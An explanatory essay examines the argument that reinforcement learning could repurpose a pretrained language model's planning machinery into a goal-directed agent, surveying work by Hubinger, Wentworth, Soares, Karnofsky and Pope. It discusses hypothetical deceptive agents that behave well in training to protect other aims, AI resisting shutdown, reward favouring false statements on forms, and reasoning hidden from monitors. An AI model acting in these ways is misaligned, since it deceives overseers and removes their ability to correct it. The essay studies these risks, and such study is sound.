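# The argument that reinforcement learning turns a predictor into an agent by redirecting its internal search

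## What is a pretrained predictor, and what counts as search inside one?

Developers first train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict text. Much of that text records people making plans and carrying them out, so a model that predicts it well may have to learn how planning works. Developers then train the same model again, rewarding it for good results. One argument in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, is that this second training could take planning ability that had served only prediction and aim it at a goal. The result would be an agent that pursues the goal in the world. To judge the argument, a reader needs to know roughly how the two kinds of training work and what "planning" inside a network would mean.

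### Training a predictor, then rewarding it

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes such a network as layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and a large model has many billions of weights, none of which are set by hand.

The first stage of training is pretraining. The network receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training software then computes a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. After billions or trillions of examples, the result is a base model, meaning a model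 trained only to predict text or other recorded data. It has no particular tendency to be helpful and simply continues the text it is given, whether that is a recipe or a quarrel.

Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the penalty. For each weight, it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the penalty, and by how much. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats. Each step starts from the current weights, so gradient descent always modifies what is already there. It is unlikely to reach a much better arrangement of the weights unless a path of small improvements leads to it.

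Fine-tuning is further training that begins from the base model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, developers keep training the model to predict text, but on a smaller, chosen set, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the training text itself. It writes several attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and gradient descent makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. Bengio and colleagues distinguish two main forms of reinforcement learning, one where the score reflects human preferences and one where software can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming.

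An outcome reward is a training signal that scores the result of a model's actions rather than each step. If a model edits twenty files and the program then passes its tests, the simplest version of the method gives every edit the same credit, including the pointless ones. In pretraining, the next passage is the same whatever the model predicts, whereas under an outcome reward, what the model writes affects what happens next, and training reinforces what it wrote based on the result.

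### What counts as search

A route planner is a concrete example of search. It has a road map and a procedure for finding paths through the map. If a driver in Los Angeles enters Seattle, the planner returns a list of roads that ends in Seattle. If she enters Denver, it uses the same map and procedure to return a different list. The destination is the planner's *target*, meaning the goal its search is currently directed toward. The planner is *retargetable* because it can plan for a different goal when only the target changes.

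*Internal search* is computation inside a neural network that takes in a goal and produces a plan for reaching it. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) counts a process as general-purpose search if it accepts goals from a fairly broad range and returns plans that achieve them or score well on them. The range need not cover every goal. A route planner, for example, handles any pair of cities but cannot schedule a meeting. The argument about language models needs a planner with a much wider range, since the people in the training text plan many kinds of things, from dinners to wars.

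Wentworth wrote the post because many readers had taken "search" to mean generating complete plans and throwing away the bad ones. A route planner built like that would generate random itineraries from Los Angeles and check whether each one ended in Seattle. With three roads to choose from at each of twenty junctions, there are about 3.5 billion itineraries, so the method is practical only for short trips. Real path-finding programs break the problem up by finding good routes from Los Angeles to San Francisco, Sacramento or Portland and building on those. The A* algorithm also uses a rule of thumb, such as straight-line distance to the destination, to choose which partial route to extend next. People do something similar when they plan a trip to the grocery store by finding a free slot in the calendar first and then picking the shop.

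A bundle of heuristics, by contrast, is a collection of learned rules of thumb, each tied to certain situations, with no general planner behind them. It is like a country without route planners where a sign at every junction shows the turn for Seattle. A driver who follows the signs gets to Seattle quickly from anywhere, because there is nothing to compute on the way. But the destination is spread over thousands of signs instead of being written in one place, so sending the traffic to Denver would mean repainting many of them.

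On an ordinary trip to Seattle, an observer could not tell whether a route planner or road signs were directing the driver. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) makes the same point with a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it does not search for ways to do so, as its designer did. The paper counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Good results alone do not show that a system has this internal structure. Interventions are more informative. If a road closes, the planner finds a detour, while the signs still direct drivers to the closed road.

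Many systems would be only partly retargetable. A commenter on Wentworth's earlier post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* brought up the chess program Stockfish. Its search could in principle serve any goal on the board, but the rules that make it fast are specific to winning. If the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible, its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth thinks good rules of thumb depend mostly on the environment and much less on the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, is as useful for planning a trip to Denver as for one to Seattle. How much of a trained network resembles Stockfish's endgame tables is an empirical question.

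Another objection is that the test is too loose. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Wentworth's post, noted that the standard formula for fitting a line to data seems to pass, since it takes in a problem and returns a solution. He would reserve the word "search" for processes that propose options and weigh them. This seems right as a matter of usage. But for the argument about reinforcement learning, the important property is that the goal is separate from the machinery used to achieve it, because only then could training change the goal and leave the machinery mostly alone.

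Another commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* distinguished two designs by how the planner gets its destination. In one, the whole system is a planner with a single goal at the top. In the other, the planner is a subroutine, and the rest of the system keeps giving it new problems. Wentworth had roughly the subroutine in mind, and replied that the goal to look for is the one in the "outermost call". A planner finding a route to Seattle may treat Los Angeles to Sacramento as a separate problem, but the outermost goal is still to reach Seattle.

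### Where the planning can happen

A language model can plan within one pass through the network, across its written reasoning, or with the help of outside software that calls the model.

One pass is the computation that turns the text so far into a single next token. It runs through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can follow one another, and none of those steps appear in the output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for this hidden planning. The network must hold a representation of a later word or idea that causes it to produce that word, and the same representation must shape the text before the word so that it fits. One of their test sentences begins "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", a model must already represent something like "accountant". They found such representations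 in Qwen-3, a family of open models, and switching them off in the 14-billion-parameter version made the correct "an" less likely. This planning spans a very short distance, and the same models seldom planned far ahead when they completed rhyming couplets.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) describes a test much closer to the route planner. The map is a star in which several roads of equal length leave a central town, and the model must name the first stop on the road that ends at a given destination. Nothing near the centre shows which road is correct, so the model has to trace the connection through every town in between. Training rewarded only the final answer. A small network trained from scratch solved roads of up to three steps, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o solved roads of up to five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not fine-tune, reached seven with a few examples in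 its prompt. Models trained to write out the steps solved roads of twenty, the longest in the experiment, after only 20 training updates.

Those limits have probably moved since. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best of the models tested before it solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Student minutes can't be converted into steps on a map, so this result doesn't replace the figure of seven, but it suggests that seven shouldn't be treated as a ceiling. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports this, finding that base models that predict text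 better also reason better without written steps, and that some changes of architecture help too.

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces while working toward an answer. Each token becomes input for the next pass, so the model can build a plan over thousands of passes that would be too large for one. Developers now train models specifically to reason this way. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes AI agents as using their reasoning text to plan their actions.

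Software outside the model can also do part of the search. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers, written reasoning and a setup in which the model kept four files listing places still to explore, places visited, dead ends and candidate answers. The files and the instructions for using them gave the model a search procedure, so it did not have to invent one. Seven of the eight models that could operate the setup were no more accurate overall than with written reasoning alone. These were small models, with at most 27 billion parameters, and the largest systems may use such tools better.

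The argument about redirected search developed around search in the weights. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) expected pretrained models to contain the "cognitive machinery" for long-term optimisation, and worried that gradient descent might repurpose it. They knew about written reasoning, but treated it as a series of predictions about what some reasoner would write next. Written reasoning has since become one of the main places where deployed systems plan. This complicates the picture of a planner with a replaceable goal, because the goal may now be stated in plain words at the start of the reasoning. The weights then contribute a tendency to write down certain goals, and many short computations that carry the plan forward.

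### Predicting an agent and being one

A network can plan without having a goal of its own. If a novel is about a courier racing to Seattle and a rival trying to stop her, a network has to work out a sensible route for the courier and a sensible ambush for the rival to predict the next page well. It plans for two opposing goals within one chapter, and stops planning for both when the story ends.

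Alignment researchers call the network a *simulator*, and the courier and the rival *simulated characters*. The network is a bit like a game engine, which follows rules to produce each frame, and the characters are like the figures on the screen, which have aims. The question of whether "the model" plans, lies or wants something is therefore ambiguous, because a character can do these things even when the network that produces it does not.

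Hubinger and colleagues add that a pure predictor would be *myopic*. It would choose each output as the best prediction at that point, and would not write something odd to make later text easier to predict. Pretraining does not reward doing so, because the model's outputs never affect the text it has to predict next. On this account, the model has machinery for long-range planning but uses it only for whichever character the text calls for. This is a hypothesis about the model's internals, and Hubinger and colleagues list rivals to it, including a loose collection of heuristics, an agent that tries to minimise its own prediction error, and a deceptive agent with an unrelated aim. They expected that only direct study of the network's internals would show how a model turns its knowledge of the world into predictions.

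In the route planner analogy, the text given to a simulator sets the destination. A *world-directed agent* picks actions for their effects on the world and keeps the same aim across situations, so its destination doesn't change with the text. Fine-tuning does not automatically turn a simulator into such an agent. A fine-tuned model may be a *conditioned predictor*, which still predicts text, but as if some fact about the text were given, such as that a competent assistant wrote it. Suppose a fine-tuned model books a flight. It may be continuing the record of an assistant who books flights, or it may be choosing whatever gets the flight booked. The customer receives the same ticket either way, but the two would behave differently if the only seat left required a false statement on the form. The conditioned predictor would stop and ask, as a competent assistant would, while a system choosing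 whatever gets the flight booked would make the false statement.

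## What is the argument, step by step?

In early 2023, Hubinger and colleagues proposed getting useful work out of language models by treating them purely as predictors. A user would describe a situation in which careful people had spent years on a problem, and the model would predict what those people wrote. The plan works only if the model is a predictor. In section 4 of their paper, they ask how likely that is and present the argument about redirected search as one way the plan could fail.

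### From predicting planners to planning

Pretraining doesn't reward long-term aims, so turning a predictor into an agent that has them would be an extra step for gradient descent. But Hubinger and colleagues expect the base model to have planning machinery already, which it uses only to predict people who plan. They limit this claim to models that predict well enough to handle other intellectual tasks at or above human level. They argue that such a model can't be just a bundle of heuristics, because predicting humans should take "some degree of optimization".

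Once a model has the machinery for planning, Hubinger and colleagues think it "might be relatively easy" for gradient descent to repurpose it, and that reinforcement learning makes this especially likely. The base model uses a plan for the courier's route only to predict what the novelist would write about her. After repurposing, the plan would directly determine what the model does.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that developers reward for being helpful. At first, the training only changes whom the model predicts, and the model settles on one very helpful agent. Suppose this agent is a travel assistant. To predict her accurately, the model has to capture how she plans a trip, but also her turns of phrase, which airlines she has never heard of and her habit of forgetting about time zones. The people rating the answers care only about getting a good trip. Hubinger and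 colleagues therefore suggest that gradient descent could cut out everything except the agent's core optimisation process, leaving a system that plans trips without predicting anyone.

Gradient descent changes the weights that affect the score, and doesn't cut parts of a network just because they are unnecessary. If the machinery for the assistant's turns of phrase has no effect on the ratings, the reward neither strengthens nor weakens it, and it may survive until some other change overwrites it. But training does weaken machinery that lowers the ratings, so the example is most convincing for the assistant's mistakes and for any scruples that lowered her ratings. If a false statement on a form gets the customer the last seat, and the rater sees only the ticket, training weakens whatever made the predicted assistant stop and ask.

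The example also doesn't specify what the surviving planner aims at. A base model's planner takes its target from the text, and this planner comes out of a simulated helpful agent, so it might inherit that agent's aim of helping. The result would then be a fairly benign agent. Hubinger and colleagues worry about a "potentially deceptive agent", one that behaves well during training to protect some other aim. The example leads to that outcome only if training also settles on a target that matches helpfulness in the training situations and differs from it elsewhere.

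### Keeping the old planner or starting over

The helpfulness example assumes that reinforcement learning builds on what the network learned in pretraining. Whether it does depends on how path-dependent training is. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) describes the two extremes. If path dependence is as high as possible, training never deletes the circuits (small pieces of learned computation) that form early on, and the finished network still uses them for the parts of the task they solved. If it is as low as possible, later training often destroys and replaces early circuits, and different training runs produce much the same network. Hebbar and Hubinger were mostly agnostic about which extreme is closer to the truth. A commenter on the post thought that some training processes are probably highly path-dependent and others aren't, which seems more likely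 than a single answer for all of machine learning.

Repurposing requires high path dependence. If reinforcement learning rebuilt the network from scratch, the base model's planner would make no difference.

Hubinger and colleagues give a second argument, for low path dependence, in which training favors the agent because it is simpler to describe. When a user prompts a base model, the condition it should predict under ("a careful travel assistant wrote this") is in the prompt and takes up no room in the weights. Reinforcement learning has to store the condition in the weights, and the right condition may be complicated. It has to specify what kind of helpful agent to predict, including how that agent acts when the customer's wishes conflict with the rules. An agent with a simple goal of its own doesn't need to store any of that. It can work out during training what the raters want and provide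 it to keep training from changing its goal.

Suppose that it takes *W* bits to describe knowledge of the world, *P* to describe planning, *C* to describe the condition and *G* to describe the simple goal. The conditioned predictor then takes *W* + *P* + *C* bits and the agent takes *W* + *P* + *G*, so the agent is simpler whenever *G* is smaller than *C*. If an idealised learner's initial preference for a model halves with each extra bit, a condition 20 bits longer than the goal would favour the agent by about a million to one. Real training differs from this idealisation, and Hubinger and colleagues do not estimate either length.

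By the same reasoning, pretraining alone is less worrying. Once a model knows a great deal about the world, "predict the next token" is a very short instruction to add, so an agent with some other goal is at most slightly simpler than a predictor. A deceptive agent would also need to know that it is in training, and pretraining gives a model only a weak incentive to learn how it fits into the world. Reinforcement learning can make that knowledge more useful.

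Repurposing depends on high path dependence, but Hubinger and colleagues think high path dependence also makes the model substantially more likely to remain a predictor, because it starts out as one. Repurposing happens only if the new training preserves the planner but not the arrangement that used it only for prediction. To preserve that arrangement, Hubinger and colleagues suggest mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning, or reducing the reward as the model's probabilities move further from the base model's. Either should force the model to stay capable of general prediction, but it's less clear that either would stop it from predicting in some situations and acting as an agent in others.

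### How confident were they?

Hubinger and colleagues called the rival hypothesis, that training on human feedback leaves the model a conditioned predictor, "plausible, but uncertain", and listed it among their open problems. They gave no probability for either hypothesis. In the conclusion they wrote that it was still "quite unclear" which kinds of fine-tuning count as conditioning a predictor.

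In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) gives probabilities for a related claim. At the start of 2024, he estimated a 20–25% chance that large amounts of outcome-based reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve influencing the world would select for misaligned agents and prove catastrophic. He estimated a 5–10% chance of catastrophic misalignment from pretraining alone, and by late 2025 had lowered that to 1–5% because larger pretrained models had continued to look like predictors. The 20–25% estimate is for catastrophe, so he presumably thinks it more likely that such reinforcement learning would produce an agent of some kind.

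Hubinger also distinguished small amounts of reinforcement learning from large ones. He thinks small amounts mostly bring out a character that the base model could already simulate, and he believed that AI companies were still largely using small amounts in late 2025. That may not last, since reinforcement learning now uses at least as much computing power as pretraining, according to the forum post *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*. The kind of task also matters to Hubinger. Training a model to run a business profitably over a long period would reward it for gathering resources and influence, but he had seen little such training so far.

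His 2025 reasoning also differs slightly from the 2023 version. He argues that long tasks in the world require a coherent agent, so enough training on them will probably produce one. That could be true even if repointing an existing planner is not the easiest change for gradient descent to make.

### The five premises

The argument that reinforcement learning redirects a predictor's internal search needs five premises. The 2023 paper doesn't present them as a list, and it leaves some of the steps unstated.

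1. General planning machinery exists after pretraining. If the base model is a bundle of heuristics instead, there is no planner to redirect. Reward would strengthen some rules and weaken others, and the model would get better at the rewarded tasks without acquiring an aim that it could pursue elsewhere. Reinforcement learning might still build a planner of its own, but it would have to do so without the shortcut that makes the argument distinctive.

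2. Training can change the planner's target separately, leaving the planner mostly as it was. Wentworth expects this because efficient planners solve a problem by calling themselves on smaller problems, which requires a target that can vary. If planning skill is tied to particular goals, as with Stockfish's endgame tables, a model that acquires a new target will be bad at reaching it until it has learned new skills.

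3. Changing the target is the easiest way for gradient descent to raise the reward. Hubinger and colleagues say only that repurposing might be relatively easy, which is a weaker claim. The most obvious competitor is a change in which character the model predicts, and another is plain improvement at the task. If one of these raises the reward with smaller changes to the weights, the planner may go on serving predictions.

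4. Reward selects a target in the world. Suppose that a model gets a reward whenever a program passes its tests. The reward fits the target "make the tests pass", but it also fits "write what a skilled programmer would write", and the second target concerns only the text. If training selects a target of that kind, the planner has a new target, but the model hasn't become a world-directed agent.

5. The new target governs behaviour across situations. If it doesn't, the model might pursue passing tests whenever it is working on code, and go back to simulating characters when someone asks for a story. It could still do damage while working on code. But it would have no single aim that it carried from one situation to another, so the prediction of a coherent agent would be wrong.

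The argument needs all five premises, so moderate doubts about each one add up quickly. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 33% chance. Even if the argument fails, reinforcement learning could still produce agents. The simple agent in the low path-dependence story inherits nothing from pretraining, so it could appear even if the first three premises are false.

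### Letting a person set the target

In August 2022, a few months before Hubinger and colleagues published their paper, Wentworth's post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget the Search* proposed redirecting a model's search on purpose. People would use interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what a network is computing, to find the planner and set its target themselves. This relies on premises 1 and 2 but not premise 3, because a human editor makes the change instead of gradient descent.

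Wentworth assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process with a replaceable target, as the 2019 paper on learned optimisation had argued. He also assumes some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that systems learning about the same world tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts. If the hypothesis is right, an AI will have an internal concept for something worth aiming at, such as what its user intends. An engineer would then locate the concept and the search process and connect the two. In a route planner, this would mean finding how the map stores Denver, finding where the program keeps its destination, and putting Denver there.

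If it worked, the method would remove the inner alignment problem, which is how to make sure that a trained system's own goal is the one its developers were training for. The developers would still have to choose a good goal. Wentworth did not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also expected that engineers would have to build the target from the AI's internal concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". He noted that if either assumption fails, the system may be less dangerous anyway, since dangerous intelligence may require a retargetable search.

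The alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised several objections in the comments on Wentworth's post, including that most of a model's planning skill might lie in coming up with plans rather than choosing among them. A model can't compare every possible plan, so it might compare ten, or a million, and choose the best. Suppose a route planner proposes only roads toward Seattle and picks the one that scores best. If an engineer changes the scoring to favour Denver, it will pick whichever Seattle road passes closest to Denver. Wentworth replied that a planner can generate rules of thumb for itself, such as straight-line distance, by first solving an easier version of the problem, like a maze without its walls. The reply shows that a retargetable planner can be efficient, but not that training would favour one over a planner with skills specific to its goal.

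Shah also doubted that anyone could retarget an adult human, even with full ability to read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, since people already take on unfamiliar jobs and figure out how to do them. But he added that most people act on stored habits most of the time, and that a person with one hardwired target would pursue it single-mindedly, quite unlike a normal human. This matters for premise 5 because a system can contain a retargetable planner and still do most things without it. Knowing the planner's target would then help little in predicting how the system usually behaves.

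Shah's most relevant question for the argument about reinforcement learning concerned the part of a system that decides what the planner should work on next. Wentworth's method seemed to replace this part with a fixed concept, such as human values. Shah asked why, if the system would still work well after that change, gradient descent wouldn't already have put a fixed concept of reward there. Wentworth answered that the engineer should replace only the overall goal, not the smaller problems. Shah accepted this as a plausible design, though he still expected real systems to rely more on skills specific to their training, with search in a minor role. Wentworth's answer doesn't explain why gradient descent would have left the overall goal for an engineer to set. His post partly allows for this problem. He expected engineers would need to reset the target repeatedly during training, while the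 search was still forming, to keep the system from becoming misaligned before they got to it.

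## What does the argument take from the "sharp left turn"?

Premises 1 and 2 describe a planner whose skill is separate from its target. The same separation is central to the *sharp left turn*, a hypothesised stage at which an AI's abilities carry over to new domains but its alignment does not. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described it in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He was writing about advanced AI in general, and the argument about redirected search needs only part of his claim.

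### One core, many possible aims

Soares imagines a company that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems learn to pursue goals that the staff describe in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and to give good answers to moral questions. Alignment looks easy. Then one system becomes able to work in fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering. Soares expects what it learned about judging how likely things are to carry over to the new fields, but not what it learned about accepting shutdown. A system can achieve almost any aim more easily if it keeps running, so one that reasons well about its aim will find reasons to resist shutdown.

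He thinks skill carries over because a system can learn the same lessons about thinking accurately and getting things done from very different tasks, much as a person can learn the same arithmetic from sharing out apples or coins. Strong enough training should therefore lead to the same general skills from many starting points, which he calls an attractor well. But the system's goal is a "free parameter" of that well, and nothing comparable pulls it toward what the developers want.

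Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, made a similar claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022). *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* defines general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics even though evolution never selected them for it. Yudkowsky thinks that a relatively simple core structure explains this ability, and that training finds this core because an AI gets feedback on its mistaken beliefs. If an AI is wrong about how much weight a beam can carry, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief. But training doesn't correct a wrong goal that scores well on every training task. Yudkowsky sees no simple core of alignment for training to find.

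He also thinks the core makes some kinds of alignment harder. He compares training a capable system to accept shutdown with training a system that understands arithmetic to answer that 222 + 222 = 555. The system may learn the exception, but the exception probably won't hold on new problems. This account would support premise 1, since a general core of intelligence would presumably include general planning. But Yudkowsky describes the core by what it would explain, not as an algorithm that someone could look for in a network's weights.

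Both writers use human evolution to support the asymmetry. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, directly or through relatives. It gave early humans hunger and sexual desire, which increased their fitness at the time. Humans later did things they had never been selected for, such as landing on the Moon. But they did not come to want genetic fitness for its own sake, and they invented contraception.

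The sharp left turn combines several claims that could be true or false separately. One is that an AI's abilities will extend to many domains that nobody trained it for. Stronger versions add that this will happen in all of these domains at once, or in a sudden jump. Another claim is that alignment methods that used to work will stop working. A third is that people won't be able to step in, because they notice too late or can't find a fix in time.

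One proposed cause of a sudden jump in capabilities closely resembles redirected search. Generic pretraining gives a model knowledge and abilities that it doesn't normally show, and a later input brings them out. For example, a few worked examples in a prompt can bring out a skill that a base model seemed to lack. Alignment methods that adjust the weights would miss this, because the input doesn't change the weights. Redirected search differs in that training brings out the abilities, and does so by changing the weights.

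### Ten episodes of reinforcement learning

In late 2022, Soares told Holden Karnofsky that Karnofsky's series of articles on AI risk had left out one of the main difficulties of alignment. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023) explores their disagreement through a thought experiment that, like the argument about redirected search, combines a very capable predictor with a little reinforcement learning.

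Karnofsky and Soares discuss a scenario in which developers pretrain a model with about 1,000 times as many weights as OpenAI's GPT-3. They stipulate that at some point in pretraining the model gains the raw ability to fill in for today's best alignment researchers. The developers then run about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly as one particular researcher would, even on questions unlike any in its training. Karnofsky and Soares ask whether the resulting AI would be dangerous. They agree that a powerful AI is dangerous if it pursues *instrumental goals*, which help with almost any aim (gaining resources, avoiding shutdown), and doesn't reliably avoid obviously dangerous acts, such as releasing a bioweapon. An AI could be safe by this definition without sharing human values in any detail.

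Karnofsky chose the set-up because it looked safe. Nobody rewards the model for ambitious results, and raters have few chances to reward harm by overlooking it. Both men thought that a fully faithful imitation of the researcher would be safe. If this training had at least a 20% chance of producing an AI that was both safe and powerful, Karnofsky would conclude that the first powerful systems might turn out safe by luck. At 10% or less, he would conclude that developers need much better methods.

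Soares expected the model to be dangerous anyway. He pictures it as a collection of small pattern-matchers, each of which gains influence when it helps to predict the researcher, here called Alice. The early ones are shallow. One predicts that Alice will say blue if someone asks for her favourite colour, and another that she will move on to the next neuron in a network when she finishes examining one. But eventually she has examined every neuron and has to work out how they fit together. A model with only shallow patterns would predict that she goes back to the first neuron or writes at length without getting anywhere. To predict what she really does, it needs patterns such as stepping back to ask what the project is for, or finding and removing obstacles. These habits help with almost any goal, and the model will still have them when it works on problems beyond its training.

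The model should also learn that Alice avoids terrible acts, but Soares expects it to learn this later and less reliably. People in the training text pursue instrumental goals constantly, while their restraint comes up less often and is ambiguous when it does. Alice doesn't murder strangers for their money, but neither would someone in her position who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, because murder would be a poor way to do it. The model could therefore attribute almost any goal to her and still predict her well.

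Once the model is working on its own, it tends to discover flaws in its instrumental habits because it can detect that it isn't gaining knowledge or options, but no similar signal reveals a flawed scruple. Scruples also get in the way of other aims, so a capable model keeps finding reasons to drop or reinterpret them. And Soares thinks that original research involves asking what one is really trying to do, a question that can lead the AI to adopt new goals.

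Karnofsky put Soares's confidence in this view at about 85%, and thought that someone who had studied the question in more detail than he had might reasonably reach 70%. Soares said his confidence came from playing both sides of an imagined game. One player describes a way in which the trained AI could go wrong, the other names training data that would have prevented it, and they continue until one of them has to propose something far-fetched. Because Soares imagines the failures himself, the game can't establish how often gradient descent would produce them.

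Karnofsky thought a realistic amount of training might teach a model to avoid egregious acts, which is a much lower bar than having good values. He also doubted, from his own sense of how creative work happens, that excellent research takes so much ambition or self-examination. He could picture a system that does it while being dumb in many ways and never reconsidering its goals. He also gave some weight to machine learning researchers who he believed had understood Soares's intuition and rejected it, though he was far from sure they had understood it.

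Karnofsky and Soares tried to agree on evidence that would settle their disagreement. Karnofsky said Soares should reconsider if an AI trained by roughly the methods of 2023 became the top contributor to a serious alignment paper while still being silly in other ways and showing few signs of reflection. Karnofsky himself would move toward Soares's view if AIs often led work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but did nothing comparable in alignment. Soares was less optimistic about getting clear evidence, because he thinks much of the alignment work that other people value is hopeless.

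### The step that is missing

The argument about redirected search takes two ideas from this reasoning. First, if predicting Alice at the frontier of her field requires general planning, a strong enough predictor will be capable of it. Second, if a system's skill doesn't determine its aim, training can get the skill right and the aim wrong. But neither Soares nor Yudkowsky defends premise 3, that changing the planner's target is the easiest way for gradient descent to raise the reward.

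In the thought experiment, Karnofsky assumes that ten episodes of reinforcement learning are enough to point the model at imitating Alice. A later review of his summary questioned why he thought so little training would be enough. Soares's worry hardly depends on those episodes, because the model picks up the dangerous habits in pretraining and its goals change later, when it reflects on them in the middle of its research. In the argument about redirected search, by contrast, the reward itself changes the goal.

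The reviewer offered an argument that comes closer to premise 3. Agency is a relatively simple concept, and agents with very different goals behave alike when they face the same incentives. Training mostly rewards this shared behaviour, so it should settle more easily on an arbitrary agent with Alice's abilities than on one with her values. But this argument only compares one agent with another, so it doesn't show that gradient descent could get from a base model to either agent more easily than to a conditioned predictor.

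Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the asymmetry in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its online supplement. One part of the supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, divides the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering toward an outcome. Two good forecasters will give similar forecasts of tomorrow's sky, because both are checked against the same sky, but two good generals may be fighting on opposite sides. Yudkowsky and Soares add that predicting well itself takes steering, since to predict physics better, a system has to plan experiments and choose what to think about next. A predictor might then have some planning machinery for its own use, besides whatever it uses to model characters. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't argue for premise 3 either.

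The supplement gives a different account of where aims come from. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* describes AIs with a "messy steering function refined from shallow heuristics". In that case, training gradually turns a bundle of heuristics into something that steers, and there may never be a finished planner to redirect. According to *Resources for Chapter 3*, AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to "want" things, in the sense that they reliably steer toward certain outcomes and adapt to obstacles. Like Hubinger's reasoning in 2025, this argument rests on the difficulty of the tasks and doesn't depend on how training produces the agent.

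### Redirection without a jump

Redirecting a model's search doesn't require a sudden jump, because gradient descent could change the search's target in small steps. Suppose that a base model plans trips for whatever traveller the prompt describes, and that raters reward it for trips they like. Early in training, it might still plan for that traveller in nearly every case and for the raters' approval in only a few. Each update could shift the balance slightly, until the model plans for approval in nearly every case. Its general ability might not change much, because it already knew how to plan, so developers who watched only for a leap in ability could miss the shift.

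The asymmetry between skill and aim can also appear on a small scale. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), a post written at the interpretability company Goodfire AI, gives the example of a model that has wrongly learned that answers to logarithm problems start with the digit 2. If the model uses a logarithm to simulate a bridge in a storm and the simulation goes wrong, it can trace the error and learn to stop relying on the rule. Another model might have learned from flawed training data to seem nice and to make people psychologically dependent on it. It may notice this about itself, but no simulation fails as a result, and it will use the values it already has to judge whether to change. Small errors in a model's values could therefore persist through any number of modest improvements in skill.

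Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, reviewed the arguments on both sides and connected the turn with AI that can learn by itself without limit. Such an AI would produce ideas, select the ones that make sense and keep building on them, as people do in science. Byrnes thought that the AI models publicly available in January 2025 could do very little of this, partly because what they worked out in one conversation didn't change their permanent knowledge. He would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years, but he expected people to waste the extra time.

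### What evolution can show

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that humanity's leap had a cause that AI training lacks. Animals learn a lot during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and only genetic changes accumulate. Human culture let each generation pass on part of what it had learned. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning survives in culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

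AI developers have no comparable reserve to release. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, and don't delete billions of steps of learning for every small improvement in the design. Pope accepts that AI could still improve very quickly by doing AI research or by seeking out its own training data. But he expects both to be less abrupt than the human case, and thinks researchers can study them in advance with existing systems.

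Pope also rejects contraception as an example of a trained system that goes wrong in a new environment. He argues that ancient and modern humans are more like two training runs, in which similar brains learned from different experiences. No ancient human learned to pursue genetic fitness and then stopped when contraception arrived.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objected to Pope's conclusion that forecasters should not refer to evolution at all if the cause of humanity's leap doesn't apply to AI, because that standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. A commenter on Pope's post added that human abilities jumped again with agriculture, long after culture had begun, which Pope's explanation doesn't obviously cover. Pope seems right that the size of humanity's leap is little evidence about the size of any leap in AI, but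 evolution may still be evidence about whether a learner ends up wanting what its training selected for.

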